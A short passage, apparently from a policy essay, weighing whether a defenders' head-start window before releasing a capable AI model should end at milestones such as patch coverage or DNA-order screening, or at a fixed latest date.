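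Commey suggests ending a window when defenders reach stated milestones, such as tested patches, coverage of widely shared open-source components and help for organizations that couldn't otherwise install fixes. A fixed date is simpler, but defenders may not have used the time by then. With milestones, slow defenders could postpone a release indefinitely, and a company that prefers to sell access would have little reason to hurry them. A latest possible date would limit this problem.

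A biological milestone could be the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders, for which IFP set a target of more than 80% by 2030. Waiting for that would mean withholding an unfiltered model for years, and a rival could publish a comparable one in the meantime. The developer should then reconsider, but a rival's release would change the decision only if its model had the same biological abilities. If the rival's open model were strong at coding but weak at biology, software attackers and defenders could use it instead, and the case for withholding the biological abilities would not change.
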